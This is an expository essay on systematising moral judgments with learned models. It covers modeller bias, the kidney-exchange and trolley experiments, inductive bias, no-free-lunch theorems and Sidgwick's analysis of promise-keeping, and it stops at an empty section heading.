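# Learning moral principles from human ethical judgments: systematisation and modeller bias

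## Moral judgments, principles and learned models

Systematising moral judgments means finding a small set of general principles that implies most of the verdicts people reach on particular cases. Moral philosophers have long done this by reflection. In the nineteenth century, for example, Henry Sidgwick tried to systematise the whole of common-sense morality. Researchers can also use machine learning: they collect a large number of human verdicts, adjust a program until it reproduces them, and try to read general principles out of the program. Part of the appeal is that the outcome seems to depend on the verdicts and not on the researchers' own moral theory. How far that is true depends on the choices the researchers have to make in the process.

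### Judgments and principles

Malory has promised to take Chris grocery shopping. As Malory is leaving, Sam phones to say that the pipes at Sam's house have broken and that Sam needs help at once. Malory goes to help Sam and breaks the promise to Chris. This case comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022). "Malory did the right thing" is a moral judgment, a verdict on one particular case. If a researcher asks people to score Malory's act from 1 to 7, or to choose between helping Sam and shopping with Chris, each answer is a rating.

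A moral principle is a general statement about which features of a case make an act right or wrong. One candidate is "breaking a promise is wrong, unless keeping it would leave someone without help in an emergency". Unlike the verdict on Malory, this principle implies verdicts on cases nobody has judged yet, such as a guest who misses a wedding to drive an injured stranger to hospital. It also offers an explanation of the verdict on Malory, in which the promise and the emergency mattered and the groceries did not. Finally, it exposes inconsistency, because anyone who approves of what Malory did and then condemns Chris for doing the same thing a week later has to find a relevant difference between the two acts or give up one of the verdicts.

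Inconsistencies of this kind are easy to produce. In a pair of cases by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, a surgeon can kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five patients, and the driver of a runaway trolley can steer it away from five people and onto one. Most people forbid the first and allow the second, though in both one person dies and five live. Neither "save the greater number" nor "never kill" fits both judgments, because the first rule would allow the surgeon to kill and the second would forbid the driver to steer onto the one. The encyclopedia describes common sense as "a bit of a mess", which moral theory is supposed to sort out in a principled way.

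Some moral principles serve as standards, which explain why acts are right or wrong, and others as guides, which people can follow when deciding what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates the difference with the stock market. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success consists in but is nearly useless as advice, while "have a diversified portfolio" is decent advice. A systematisation meant to explain people's judgments needs standards, not just rules of thumb that agree with most verdicts.

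### Fitting a model to ratings

A learned model is a program whose internal numbers researchers set by fitting it to examples. A study of kidney allocation illustrates this on a small scale. Some patients who need a kidney have a willing but incompatible donor, and a kidney exchange lets these patients trade donors. A computer searches for the combination of trades that yields the most transplants, but several combinations often tie. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used lay people's moral choices to break such ties.

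The researchers described each imaginary patient by three features, or properties that the model takes into account: age (30 or 70), drinking before the diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and general health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission). Three features with two values each make eight types of patient and 28 possible pairs. The researchers recruited 289 people online and asked each of them, for all 28 pairs, which patient should receive a single available kidney. This gave 8,092 ratings.

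To these they fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard tool for ranking players from the results of their matches. Each type of patient *i* has a score *p*ᵢ, and the probability that a rater prefers *i* to *j* is

*P*(*i* over *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

Fitting means searching for the scores that bring these probabilities as close as possible to the choices people made. Freedman and colleagues give an invented example with three patients. Of 100 raters, 63 prefer *a* to *b*, 72 prefer *a* to *c*, and 58 prefer *b* to *c*. The best-fitting scores are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, from which the model predicts 64, 71 and 59. The residual is the gap between the predicted and actual results, here one rater in a hundred for each pair. No choice of scores removes all three residuals, because the predictions depend only on the ratios between scores, and three scores give only two independent ratios with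 which to match three results.

In the real data, a young, otherwise healthy light drinker scored 1. The same patient scored 0.236 with skin cancer in remission, and 0.103 as a heavy drinker without cancer. From these scores, the formula predicts that about seven in ten raters would choose the light drinker with cancer in remission over the heavy drinker without cancer.

A model's close fit to the ratings it was fitted to proves little on its own, because a model with enough parameters can reproduce each rating, including any noise. Researchers therefore usually hold back some judged cases, fit the model to the rest, and test how well it predicts the verdicts on the held-out cases. This test is useful but limited, because the held-out cases normally come from the same batch as the others. Awad, Levine and colleagues point out in *Computational ethics* that matching patterns of human judgment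 breaks down in situations for which there are no closely analogous judgments, such as rationing beds and ventilators in an outbreak of a new disease. A model could predict verdicts about held-out kidney patients very well and still be no use for those rationing decisions.

Perfect prediction would not amount to a principle either. Generalists think morality rests on principles and particularists deny it, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both generally accept that a complete mapping from descriptions of cases to verdicts would not count as a principle, even if it were never wrong. Such a mapping would be an enormous list full of irrelevant detail, and it would explain nothing. The eight kidney scores are a small example. They rank every type of patient in the study but do not explain why heavy drinkers come lower. Raters may have blamed them for their illness, expected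 them to ruin the new kidney, or simply disliked drinkers. Freedman and colleagues make a related complaint about machine learning in general. They say people want to know why an act is wrong as well as that it is wrong, since otherwise nobody can justify a controversial decision or check whether the system is working properly.

### What people judge and what is right

Surveys can settle the descriptive claim that most people would give a kidney to the younger patient, but surveys alone cannot settle the normative claim that the younger patient ought to get it. In Germany, a commission set up in 2016 drew up ethical rules for self-driving cars, one of which conflicted with public opinion. As Awad and colleagues recount, the commission prohibited the use of victims' ages in deciding whom a car should spare, while opinion research found the public typically willing to spare the young over the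 old. A model that predicted public opinion perfectly would break the commission's rule, but this would not show whether the public or the commission was mistaken.

A systematisation of moral judgments can be offered as a descriptive or a normative claim. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which introduced Delphi, a large model of everyday moral judgment, has an explicitly descriptive aim. For that purpose, prejudiced judgments are as useful as wise ones, and the model fails only if it predicts badly. To offer the same principles as normative, the modeller must also assume that the judgments are evidence of what is right. Philosophers usually restrict this assumption to considered judgments, which people make with care, relevant knowledge and no personal stake. Some reject even the restricted assumption, arguing that if social or evolutionary pressures unconnected to moral truth produced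 our intuitions, organising those intuitions into principles does not make them more trustworthy.

### Where the modeller comes in

The modeller is whoever builds the systematisation, whether a philosopher or a team training a program. Modeller bias is the part of the resulting principles that comes from the modeller's choices rather than from the judgments. It does not require prejudice, bad faith or carelessness. It can enter through the choice of cases and raters, the features and form of the model, the wording of the principles, and the decision about which judgments to discard.

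The choices of cases and raters come first because a model can only reflect the verdicts that someone collected. The kidney raters came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and the researchers warn that these raters may not represent the general population. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example with more at stake, a self-driving car that learns from its occupants how fast to drive. Fast driving suits the occupants but pollutes the air for other people, who have no say in what the car learns.

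To limit their own influence on the choice of features, Freedman and colleagues asked 100 other people to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. The researchers still sorted the answers into categories, dropped attributes that the existing American system already used, and kept only the three most popular categories that remained. These were age, with 80 mentions in favour, health-related behaviour, with 53, and general health, with 44. Whether a patient had dependents got 18 mentions and was left out, so no rater had to weigh a patient with small children against one without. The researchers concede that the instructions probably inflated the count for age by giving it as an example.

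The form of the model matters as much as the features. The researchers estimated their scores twice, once with a separate score for each type of patient and once from a single weight per attribute. On the second method, heavy drinking counts against a patient as much at 30 as at 70. Philosophers dispute whether reasons work this way. Holists about reasons hold that a consideration can count in favour of an act in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. For example, the fact that a remark would be funny is sometimes a reason to make it and sometimes a reason to keep quiet. A model with one fixed weight per feature cannot represent such a reversal, however many ratings it is fitted to. Separate scores avoid the assumption, but the result is only a table of scores. Pooling many people's ratings into one set of scores is a further choice of form, and Baum and Slavkovik observe in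 *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that systems meant to follow human values often combine people's views only implicitly or indirectly.

Somebody then has to put the result into words. Raters in the kidney study gave more weight to drinking than to skin cancer. Both "patients who contributed to their own illness should come second" and "heavy drinkers should come second" fit that finding, but only the first applies to smokers. This is a small instance of underdetermination, in which the same judgments fit several principles. Freedman and colleagues caution that the finding may not extend to other habits, such as drinking soda.

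Discarding judgments is perhaps the most delicate choice, but few people think modellers can avoid it. People show racial and gender biases that they themselves reject, and reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgments to each other until they agree, involves giving up some judgments. Awad and colleagues discuss building systems around what the public would believe without ignorance, confusion, bias or excessive emotion, but someone has to decide which emotions are excessive. Starting from the same two judgments, a modeller who dismisses the horror at the murderous surgeon as squeamishness will end up with "save the greater number", while one who keeps the horror and discards the verdict on the trolley driver will end up with a ban on killing.

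### Harmless and loaded assumptions

Some of these choices make little difference to the result. In the kidney study, the fitted scores had large gaps between them, running from 1 at the top to 0.003 at the bottom, and the researchers doubted that the gaps measured moral importance. So they kept the ranking but replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones from 1 down to 0.993, and ran the simulated exchange again. Almost the same patients got kidneys, so the size of the gaps was a harmless assumption in this exchange.

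The choice of gaps between the scores is harmless only because the program always maximises the number of transplants first and uses the scores just to break ties. The raters never chose that rule. They never compared one patient with two, so the researchers thought it inappropriate to use the scores for such decisions. Their caution is sensible, but the rule is not harmless, because it settles in advance the moral question of whether numbers always come before the claims of particular patients. If the program had used the scores for that question too, the choice of gaps would have determined who lived. With the fitted scores, a single patient of the most favoured type would outweigh more than 350 of the least favoured, while with evenly spaced scores any two patients would outweigh any one.

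### A strong and a weak form of the question

The strong form of the question is whether principles can be learned from human judgments without assuming any moral theory. Freedman and colleagues describe "bottom-up" approaches, which train programs on judged cases, as attempts to avoid assuming one. They call their own method a hybrid, with some minimal theory in the form of a list of morally relevant features. A survey, *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), found no work that used ethical principles in a purely bottom-up way. It also noted that a program with no prior definition of an ethical principle has no way to identify one, a problem that more data would not solve.

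Baum argues that the strong form is impossible for any system built on society's views. Society has no single aggregate view, because the aggregate depends on whose views count and how they are measured and combined. Designers have to make these choices before the learning starts. If they leave the choices to the system, somebody must still set up the process for making them. He notes that women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. A modeller who systematised just one person's judgments would not have to combine views, but would still have to choose the cases and features.

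The argument looks sound, but it shows only that somebody must choose, not how much each choice affects the result. In the kidney study, using evenly spaced scores hardly changed it. It is therefore still worth asking the weak form of the question, whether the modeller's influence can be visible, tested and open to change. A modeller who meets this standard states each choice, reruns the work with reasonable alternatives, reports which principles survive, and provides data and a program that someone with other moral views can use to repeat the work. The kidney study partly meets it. The study discloses the prompt about age, publishes its code and varies the scores, but its experiments never add a fourth attribute or relax the rule that numbers come first. Even a more thorough modeller can test only the alternatives that somebody has thought of, which is a good reason to let people with rival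 moral theories propose them.

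## Why judgments alone do not single out a principle

Two ratings are enough to leave the principle underdetermined. In an invented example, raters score how acceptable an act is from 0 to 100. They give 80 to diverting a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one, and 30 to pushing a man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley before it reaches the five. Both acts kill one person and save five, so the modeller has to explain the 50-point gap some other way. The push has two features that the diversion lacks, and either could explain the gap. It uses the man as a means, because the plan works only if the trolley hits him, and it involves physical force against him.

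A rule based on either feature fits the ratings with residuals of zero. Both rules start from 80. The means rule subtracts 50 if the act uses a person as a means, and the force rule subtracts 50 if the act uses force on a person. Their predictions differ for a case that nobody has rated yet, in which someone presses a switch, a trapdoor opens under the man and he falls in front of the trolley. This uses him as a means without force, so the means rule predicts 30 and the force rule predicts 80.

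There are infinitely many rules in between. If a rule subtracts *m* points for using a person as a means and *f* points for force, it fits both ratings whenever

*m* + *f* = 50

A learning program has to choose one of these rules. Many programs prefer small weights, usually measured by the sum of their squares. Putting the whole penalty on one feature gives 50² = 2,500, while an even split gives 25² + 25² = 1,250. The program therefore splits the penalty evenly and predicts 55 for the trapdoor, although the ratings support 55 no better than 30 or 80. Its preference for small weights is an inductive bias, meaning anything that makes a learning method prefer one of several rules that fit the same data equally well. Other preferences give different results. A program that adds up the two penalties without squaring them gets 50 however the penalty is divided, so the rules tie. A program that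 prefers rules with fewer features ranks the means rule and the force rule equally, ahead of any split.

Suppose the raters now judge the trapdoor case and give it 65. That refutes the means rule, the force rule and the even split. If the rule is additive, with a fixed penalty for each feature, the penalties must be 15 for means and 35 for force. In a fourth case, someone has to sprint across a narrow footbridge to reach the switch that diverts the trolley, and will knock a man to his death on the way. The collision involves force, but the man's death does nothing to save the five, so the additive rule predicts 45. A conditional rule, which subtracts 15 for using a person as a means and another 35 only if the agent uses force in doing so, fits the three existing ratings just as well but predicts 80.

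| Case (invented ratings) | Means | Force | Rating | Means rule | Force rule | Even split | Additive rule | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | no | no | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Push | yes | yes | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Trapdoor | yes | no | 65 | 30 | 80 | 55 | 65 | 65 |
| Collision | no | yes | none yet | 80 | 30 | 55 | 45 | 80 |

The additive and conditional rules differ morally as well as numerically. On the additive rule, force against a person always counts against an act, whereas on the conditional rule it matters only when the act also uses a person, which it makes worse. Holists about reasons expect this kind of dependence, though the conditional rule is still a principle and so gives particularism little support.

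### Experiments that separated means from force

Psychologists have tested cases closely similar to all four. Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, studied what they call personal force, which is present when the agent's muscles generate the force that directly hits the victim. Pushing someone by hand or with a pole counts as personal force, but shooting someone or opening a trapdoor does not.

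In their first experiment, people recruited in public places in New York and Boston each rated one version of the footbridge case on a nine-point scale. The agent pushed the man by hand, pushed him with a pole, or dropped him through a trapdoor with a switch either near the man or far away. Ratings did not differ significantly between hand and pole, or between the near and distant switch, but they were significantly lower for the pole than for the near switch. The agent uses the man as a means in all four versions, so the means rule, which predicts the same rating for each, cannot fully explain the ratings.

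The second experiment varied means and force separately. The collision on the footbridge involved force alone. In the case with means alone, the agent turned the trolley onto a side track that loops back towards the five, where one man's body would stop it. In a matching case with neither feature, a heavy weight behind the man would stop the trolley instead. In the case with both, the agent had to shove a man off the bridge to reach the switch. Only the case with both features got significantly lower ratings than the others.

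Greene and colleagues then reanalysed ratings of 19 dilemmas from an earlier study, on a seven-point scale. The averages were 4.25 with neither feature, 3.58 with means alone, 2.92 with both and 4.53 with force alone. An additive rule fitted to the first three averages subtracts 0.67 for means and 0.66 for force, so it predicts 3.59 for force alone, almost a full point too low. The conditional rule predicts 4.25, which is much closer. Only three of the dilemmas had both features, so the exact averages are not very reliable, but as in the second experiment, force lowered ratings only when it was combined with using someone as a means. Using someone as a means without force lowered ratings in the 19 dilemmas but not in the looping-track cases.

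The result also depends on how the researchers coded the cases. They counted the shove as harm used as a means because the agent pushes the man deliberately and has to do so to reach the switch. But the agent doesn't use the man's body, and the plan would work equally well if he survived the fall. Greene and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and note that one could raise it even about the original footbridge case, where the agent needs the man's body to stop the trolley but does not strictly need him to die. A modeller who reserves "means" for plans that use the victim's body would code both the shove and the collision as force without means. No rule built from those two features could then explain why people rated the two cases differently.

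A much larger replication supports the effect of force but leaves partly open whether force matters more when the harm is a means. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, collected ratings from 27,502 people in 45 countries, grouped into Western, Southern and Eastern clusters. The researchers excluded about 81 per cent of these people from the main analysis, many because they already knew such dilemmas. Force lowered ratings in all three clusters. In the Western cluster, it lowered ratings of the trolley cases by about 1.2 points more, on a nine-point scale, when the harm was a means than when it was a side-effect. The Eastern results were inconclusive, and the Southern ones varied with the dilemma and with whom the researchers excluded. Both clusters fell far short of the planned 1,800 people, with 323 and 690 in the trolley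 analysis, so these results are poor evidence that people there follow a different rule.

The Southern result is also a real example of inductive bias. Bago and colleagues required a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, of at least 10. The Southern trolley ratings gave 9.35. A Bayes factor depends partly on how large an effect the researchers treat as plausible beforehand. They used 0.19 and report that with 0.21 the same ratings would have counted as strong evidence.

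Even a settled pattern of ratings does not show why people respond to force. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* illustrates this with a driver who swerves and kills an old lady, either by hitting her directly or by hitting a scaffold that collapses on her. Earlier research suggests that people will find swerving more appropriate in the scaffold version. They may be less reluctant to do harm in that version, more drawn to the better overall outcome, or both. All three explanations predict the same ratings, but a principle against doing harm is very different from one about outcomes.

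### Simplicity depends on vocabulary

Simplicity is a natural way to choose between rules that fit equally well, but a rule can be simple in one vocabulary and complicated in another. The standard illustration is the word "grue", invented by the American philosopher Nelson Goodman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a thing is grue if it is green and examined before some future time *t*, or blue and not examined before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", but the grue hypothesis predicts that emeralds first examined after *t* will be blue.

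Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on the language used to define it. This answers the objection that "grue" is contrived because its definition mentions a time and that of "green" does not. Suppose "bleen" describes things that are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. A person who grew up speaking of grue and bleen things would have to mention *t* to define "green", so neither language is simpler than the other when each is judged by its own standards.

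The same trick works on the first two trolley ratings. Call an act "mixed" if it uses a person as a means or uses force, but not both. The trapdoor and the collision are mixed, and the diversion and the push are not. A modeller who records "means" and "mixed" for each case has the same information as one who records "means" and "force", because either pair is enough to work out the missing feature. But the push now has only one of the recorded features, means, so a program designed to keep weights small puts the whole penalty on means and predicts 30 for the trapdoor. If the modeller records "force" and "mixed" instead, it predicts 80. With "means" and "force" it predicted 55. These predictions differ even though the ratings, the program and the information about each case are the same. Changing the units can have a similar effect. If the modeller keeps "means" and "force" but records force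 as 0 or 2 instead of 0 or 1, the program predicts 70.

Nobody would seriously describe acts as "mixed" in this sense, and Goodman's own solution builds on that reaction. He prefers words that people have already used in many past predictions, which he calls entrenched. This is sensible for emeralds, but it creates a problem in ethics. The distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side-effect goes back to Thomas Aquinas and is the core of the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harms as side-effects that it forbids as means. "Personal force", by contrast, is a recent term from psychology. A modeller who goes by entrenchment will therefore favour the means rule before looking at any ratings. That preference may be reasonable, since a distinction that has survived centuries of argument probably has some merit, but it comes from the history of moral theory rather than from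 the raters.

Modellers also have to choose a vocabulary in ordinary work. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) tests models of the same moral decisions in two vocabularies, one with a value for each type of character and one with values for more abstract moral dimensions. Formal versions of reflective equilibrium that give weight to simplicity also depend on a choice of vocabulary. In machine learning, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by treating a measure of complexity as a language for describing rules, since the measure assigns each rule a length. A method that picks the shortest rule consistent with the data therefore picks the one that is shortest in that language.

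Mathematical theory gives some support to a preference for simplicity, but it does not remove the dependence on vocabulary. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that a whole class of rules can be simple in the sense of being too rigid to fit every possible pattern. Additive rules, for example, form a more rigid class than rules that give each combination of features its own penalty. Theorems show that if the class is simple enough and the data are plentiful, a rule's success on the cases used to fit it is a good guide to its success on new cases of the same kind. Recent explanations of why large neural networks predict so well appeal instead to the simplicity of the single rule the network learns, such as its small weights or short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that these explanations lack a theorem connecting such properties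 to success on new cases, and that calling the properties "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar principle of method.

Under stricter conditions, picking the shortest rule consistent with the data does come with a guarantee. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* gives a theorem for cases where the description language is fixed beforehand and the new cases are of the same kind as the old. The guarantee is strong only if the correct rule is short in that language, so the choice of language still matters.

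The theorems about classes also don't show that a simple class contains a good rule. The additive rule for the 19 dilemmas belongs to a simpler class than a rule that lets the effect of force depend on means, but it was wrong about the effect of force on its own.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems show that no program working from data alone can avoid the difficulty in the trolley example, however clever it is. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A diner has tried six kinds and found none tasty. The other two could still turn out in four ways: neither is tasty, both are, or only one or the other is. Any method's predictions for these two are completely right in one of the four possibilities, half right in two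 and completely wrong in one. Averaged over the four, every method is right half the time, including the sensible one that expects two more bad bowls and the perverse one that expects two good ones.

The arithmetic is the same if "tasty" becomes "wrong" and the bowls become acts with three features. However, the average treats all four possibilities as equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the six known bowls then carry no information about the others. If the world has some regularity, some methods do better than others. The arithmetic therefore shows only that every method that draws a conclusion from data alone has an inductive bias.

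Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that many standard methods should be seen as taking two inputs, the data and a model that the user supplies, rather than as working from data alone. Theory can show that these methods do as well as possible relative to that model. A modeller of moral judgments can likewise report, for instance, that if means and force each carry a fixed penalty, the best estimates of those penalties are 15 and 35. Critics can then see the assumption and replace it. But the theory does not determine which model to supply. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) similarly criticises standard statistics for needing a starting preference among hypotheses to draw any useful conclusion but offering no guidance on choosing one, which leaves the choice to human design.

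Testing rival models on held-out cases is not a neutral way to choose between them either. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), scientists' habit of choosing between methods by their success on held-out data must itself correspond to a bias towards some patterns over others. The habit works well in practice, though, and few people would give it up.

### When more data helps

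More ratings help only if the rival rules disagree about the cases that people rate. A million more ratings of the diversion and the push would make the 80 and the 30 very precise but give no reason to prefer either the means rule or the force rule. A rating of the trapdoor case refutes both rules. Two yes-or-no features make four combinations, and once people have rated all four, the ratings settle, apart from noise, what rules written in those features should predict. But each added feature doubles the number of combinations, so ten features make 1,024 and twenty make more than a million. Modellers therefore have to assume that people would rate most combinations as expected, or choose cases on which serious rival rules disagree.

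More data of the same kind cannot separate features that nobody varied independently. An earlier study had reported that people object to physical contact between agent and victim. Ordinary pushing involves both contact and force, so someone had to think of having the agent push with a pole to separate them. Greene and colleagues also tried this with an overloaded speedboat, where the agent can save five swimmers only by getting rid of a passenger who cannot swim. Contact made almost no difference when force was the same. On a seven-point scale, pushing the passenger overboard was rated 2.28 by hand and 2.33 with an oar, while accelerating so that the passenger tumbled out was rated 3.3.

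A modeller can also overlook features in the wording of a case. Earlier experiments had found that people judge the looping-track case more harshly when the man's body stops the trolley than when the weight does. Greene and colleagues found no such difference, and they attribute the earlier result to a description that called the man a "heavy object" in one version but not in the other. Raters' own assumptions can also add features to a case. People who expected the agent's plan to turn out worse in real life than in the story gave lower ratings, so some of them may have been judging a different case from the one described. Greene and colleagues could adjust for this only because they had asked people what they expected. They warn that people may also form such expectations after reaching a verdict, to rationalise it.

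A very large dataset can still be limited by a narrow experimental design. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) reports a search for missing features in data from the Moral Machine, a website that collected moral choices on a huge scale. The two features the researchers identified were among six contrasts that the website's designers had built into the experiment.

Asking raters for their reasons adds a different kind of evidence. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares the principles that human annotators and language models cite for ethical judgments. In one group of cases, people cited keeping promises more often than any other principle, at 26.9 per cent, while the models cited it far less and cited harm, respect and justice more. A modeller who looks only at verdicts would miss that difference. But the principle a person cites need not be the one that produced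 the verdict, so stated reasons are best used to suggest new test cases.

### Checks for modeller bias

Researchers can test how much the results depend on the modelling team by giving several independent teams the same ratings and comparing their principles and their predictions about unrated cases. With only the first two trolley ratings, teams using the three vocabularies would have predicted 30, 55 and 80 for the trapdoor, and readers would have seen that the ratings did not settle the matter. Agreement between teams is less informative, because they may have had the same philosophical education or used the same software with its default settings. The test works better if the teams hold rival moral theories and receive the full text of each case, so that they can choose their own features.

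A single team can do something similar by reporting every model that fits about as well as the best one. Once the trapdoor has its rating of 65, the additive rule and the conditional rule are the two ends of a range. Under the rules between them, force lowers the rating by itself and lowers it more when it accompanies means. The rules in this range predict ratings from 45 to 80 for the collision, but they all predict 30 for a second case of pushing someone in front of a trolley. This shows readers that the ratings support the verdict on pushing but leave the collision open. The team still decides which rules to consider and how close to the best fit a model must come to be reported. If it considers only additive rules, it will report 45 for the collision with no range, and the result will look far more certain than it is.

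Registering predictions in advance addresses a different problem, which is that modellers may adjust their rule or analysis after seeing the ratings. Bago and colleagues submitted their hypotheses and methods to a journal before running their study, so readers can find their failed predictions as easily as their successful ones. The editors' first decision letter on the plan, dated July 2019, is in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. Bago and colleagues had expected a stronger combined effect of means and force in more collectivist cultures, but the registered analysis gave no clear evidence of one. They had also expected smaller effects when they included people who already knew the trolley problem, but the effects were equal or larger.

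Their study mostly repeated dilemmas of a known type, but cases of a new design would test a rule more severely. Greene and colleagues left open whether pulling or throwing a person counts the same as pushing. Before anyone collects verdicts, a team that believes in the conditional rule could register the numerical ratings it predicts for pulling the man off the footbridge and for pulling him aside and over the edge when he is merely in the way. A team that thinks people object to something else about pushing could register its own numbers for the same cases. Exact numbers matter because if both teams predicted only "lower" ratings, both could probably claim to have been right.

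## How Sidgwick and Ross put common-sense morality in order

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher at Cambridge, tried to systematise common-sense morality without ratings or statistics. In *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Sidgwick (1907) examined the rules that thoughtful people around him accepted, such as "keep your promises" and "tell the truth", to find out whether any could serve as a first principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004), he wanted to study ethics with the "disinterested curiosity" that had served physics so well. His ten-chapter survey led him to utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total happiness for everyone it affects. Half a century later, the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross began from much the same rules and kept most of them. Since they started from such similar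 rules, much of the difference between their results must come from how they handled them.

### Promise-keeping and its exceptions

Sidgwick took each ordinary rule, made it precise, and tested it on hard cases. He expected promise-keeping to do best because it seemed to him simpler, more certain and more definite than the other rules. He thought that if common sense contained an axiom, it was probably this one.

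The rule was easy to make precise at first. A promise binds only in the sense both parties understood at the time. The person who received it can cancel it, and it cannot override a definite earlier obligation, since otherwise people could escape any duty by promising not to do it. Sidgwick thought everyone would accept these refinements once they heard them, much as people who could not have defined a circle recognise the definition as what they meant by roundness.

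Even the last refinement needs qualifying, because promises do override some duties. In Sidgwick's example, a man who has promised all his spare money to an undeserving friend must refuse a deserving hospital that he might otherwise have had a duty to support. It is much less clear whether the promise also comes before giving his children a good education.

Promises obtained by fraud are harder to judge. Suppose Ann promises to lend Ben money after he lies about why he needs it. If she made the promise conditional on his story, it lapses. If she made it unconditionally, but both of them know she would never have made it without the lie, most people would probably still release her. Sidgwick found common sense unclear about cases where the lie was only one of her reasons, or where Ben merely hinted at something false or kept quiet about something important. He found it unclear, too, about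 promises made partly under threat. He noted that the law often enforces a sale when the seller kept quiet about a defect, but he did not think this settled the moral question.

Suppose a man promises his dying aunt to keep her savings in a particular bank, and years later the bank looks likely to fail. If she were alive, everyone would agree that she ought to release him, though people would disagree about what he should do if she refused. Now that she is dead, nobody can release him. Some people would say he must still do exactly what he promised, and others that the promise no longer binds him. Most, Sidgwick thought, would tell him to do what his aunt would have wanted. However, a promise does not normally commit anyone to the other person's wider aims, and it is difficult to know what someone would have wanted in circumstances she never considered. Another solution is to treat every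 promise as conditional on circumstances staying roughly the same, but Sidgwick objected that this makes the duty much less definite.

Promises can also turn out to be harmful. No one thinks a promise obliges a person to hand over poison, even to someone who stubbornly believes it is wholesome food. But in many milder cases, the promiser thinks keeping the promise will hurt the other person, who disagrees. Sidgwick asked at what point the promiser should give way, and found no clear answer in common sense.

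Sidgwick's final version of the rule has seven conditions. He claimed that people clearly agree a promise is binding only if the promiser knows how the other person understood it, the other person could cancel it but does not want to, and no force or fraud was involved. Keeping it must not conflict with a definite earlier obligation, harm the person who received it, or require a disproportionate sacrifice from the promiser. Circumstances must also not have changed materially. If any condition fails, people no longer clearly agree that the promise is binding.

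### Four tests and three axioms

Sidgwick judged the results by four tests for a self-evident axiom. Its terms had to be clear and precise. It had to seem self-evident on careful reflection, because habit and desire can pass for insight. People often see what is polite as quickly as they see what is right, although etiquette rests only on custom. An axiom also had to be consistent with other axioms. Finally, competent judges had to agree about it. Sidgwick thought a person could not be certain of a proposition if someone else denied it and there was no more reason to suspect an error in the other person's mind than in their own.

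The short version of the promise rule seems self-evident and almost everyone accepts it, but it is vague and conflicts with other duties. The version with seven conditions is clearer and conflicts with them less often, but it no longer seems self-evident, and people disagree about the conditions. Sidgwick found the same pattern in other rules. The duty to tell the truth might forbid only false statements, or also true ones that someone will foreseeably misunderstand, and common-sense morality allows some lies to children, invalids and robbers. Hurka (2014) recounts in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology* that the duty of gratitude might depend on the size of the favour or the effort behind it, and that justice might require respecting established expectations or reforming the practices that created them. Sidgwick concluded that none of the ordinary rules is an axiom, but not that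 people should drop them, since they may be perfectly adequate for ordinary people in ordinary circumstances.

The principles he thought did pass are far more abstract. The axiom of justice forbids treating two people differently unless their natures or circumstances differ in a relevant way. The axiom of prudence requires equal concern for all parts of one's life, so a smaller good now should not take priority over a greater good later. The axiom of benevolence requires each person to regard anyone else's good as much as their own, unless the other person's good is smaller, less certain or harder to bring about. Sidgwick found the last two as self-evident as the mathematical axiom that adding equals to equals gives equals. He conceded that such principles are too abstract to settle what anyone should do in a particular case.

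The fourth test depends on whose agreement counts. Sidgwick asked each reader to consult their own conscience and also the common sense of "the body of persons on whose moral judgment [the reader] is prepared to rely". Readers can therefore restore agreement whenever they like by no longer relying on anyone who disagrees with them. Sidgwick also decided what to collect from these people. *Two Conceptions of Common-Sense Morality* (2016) criticises him for concentrating on general beliefs about right and wrong action, which drew attention away from the wider dispositions those beliefs express.

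### Why Sidgwick thought common sense was utilitarian

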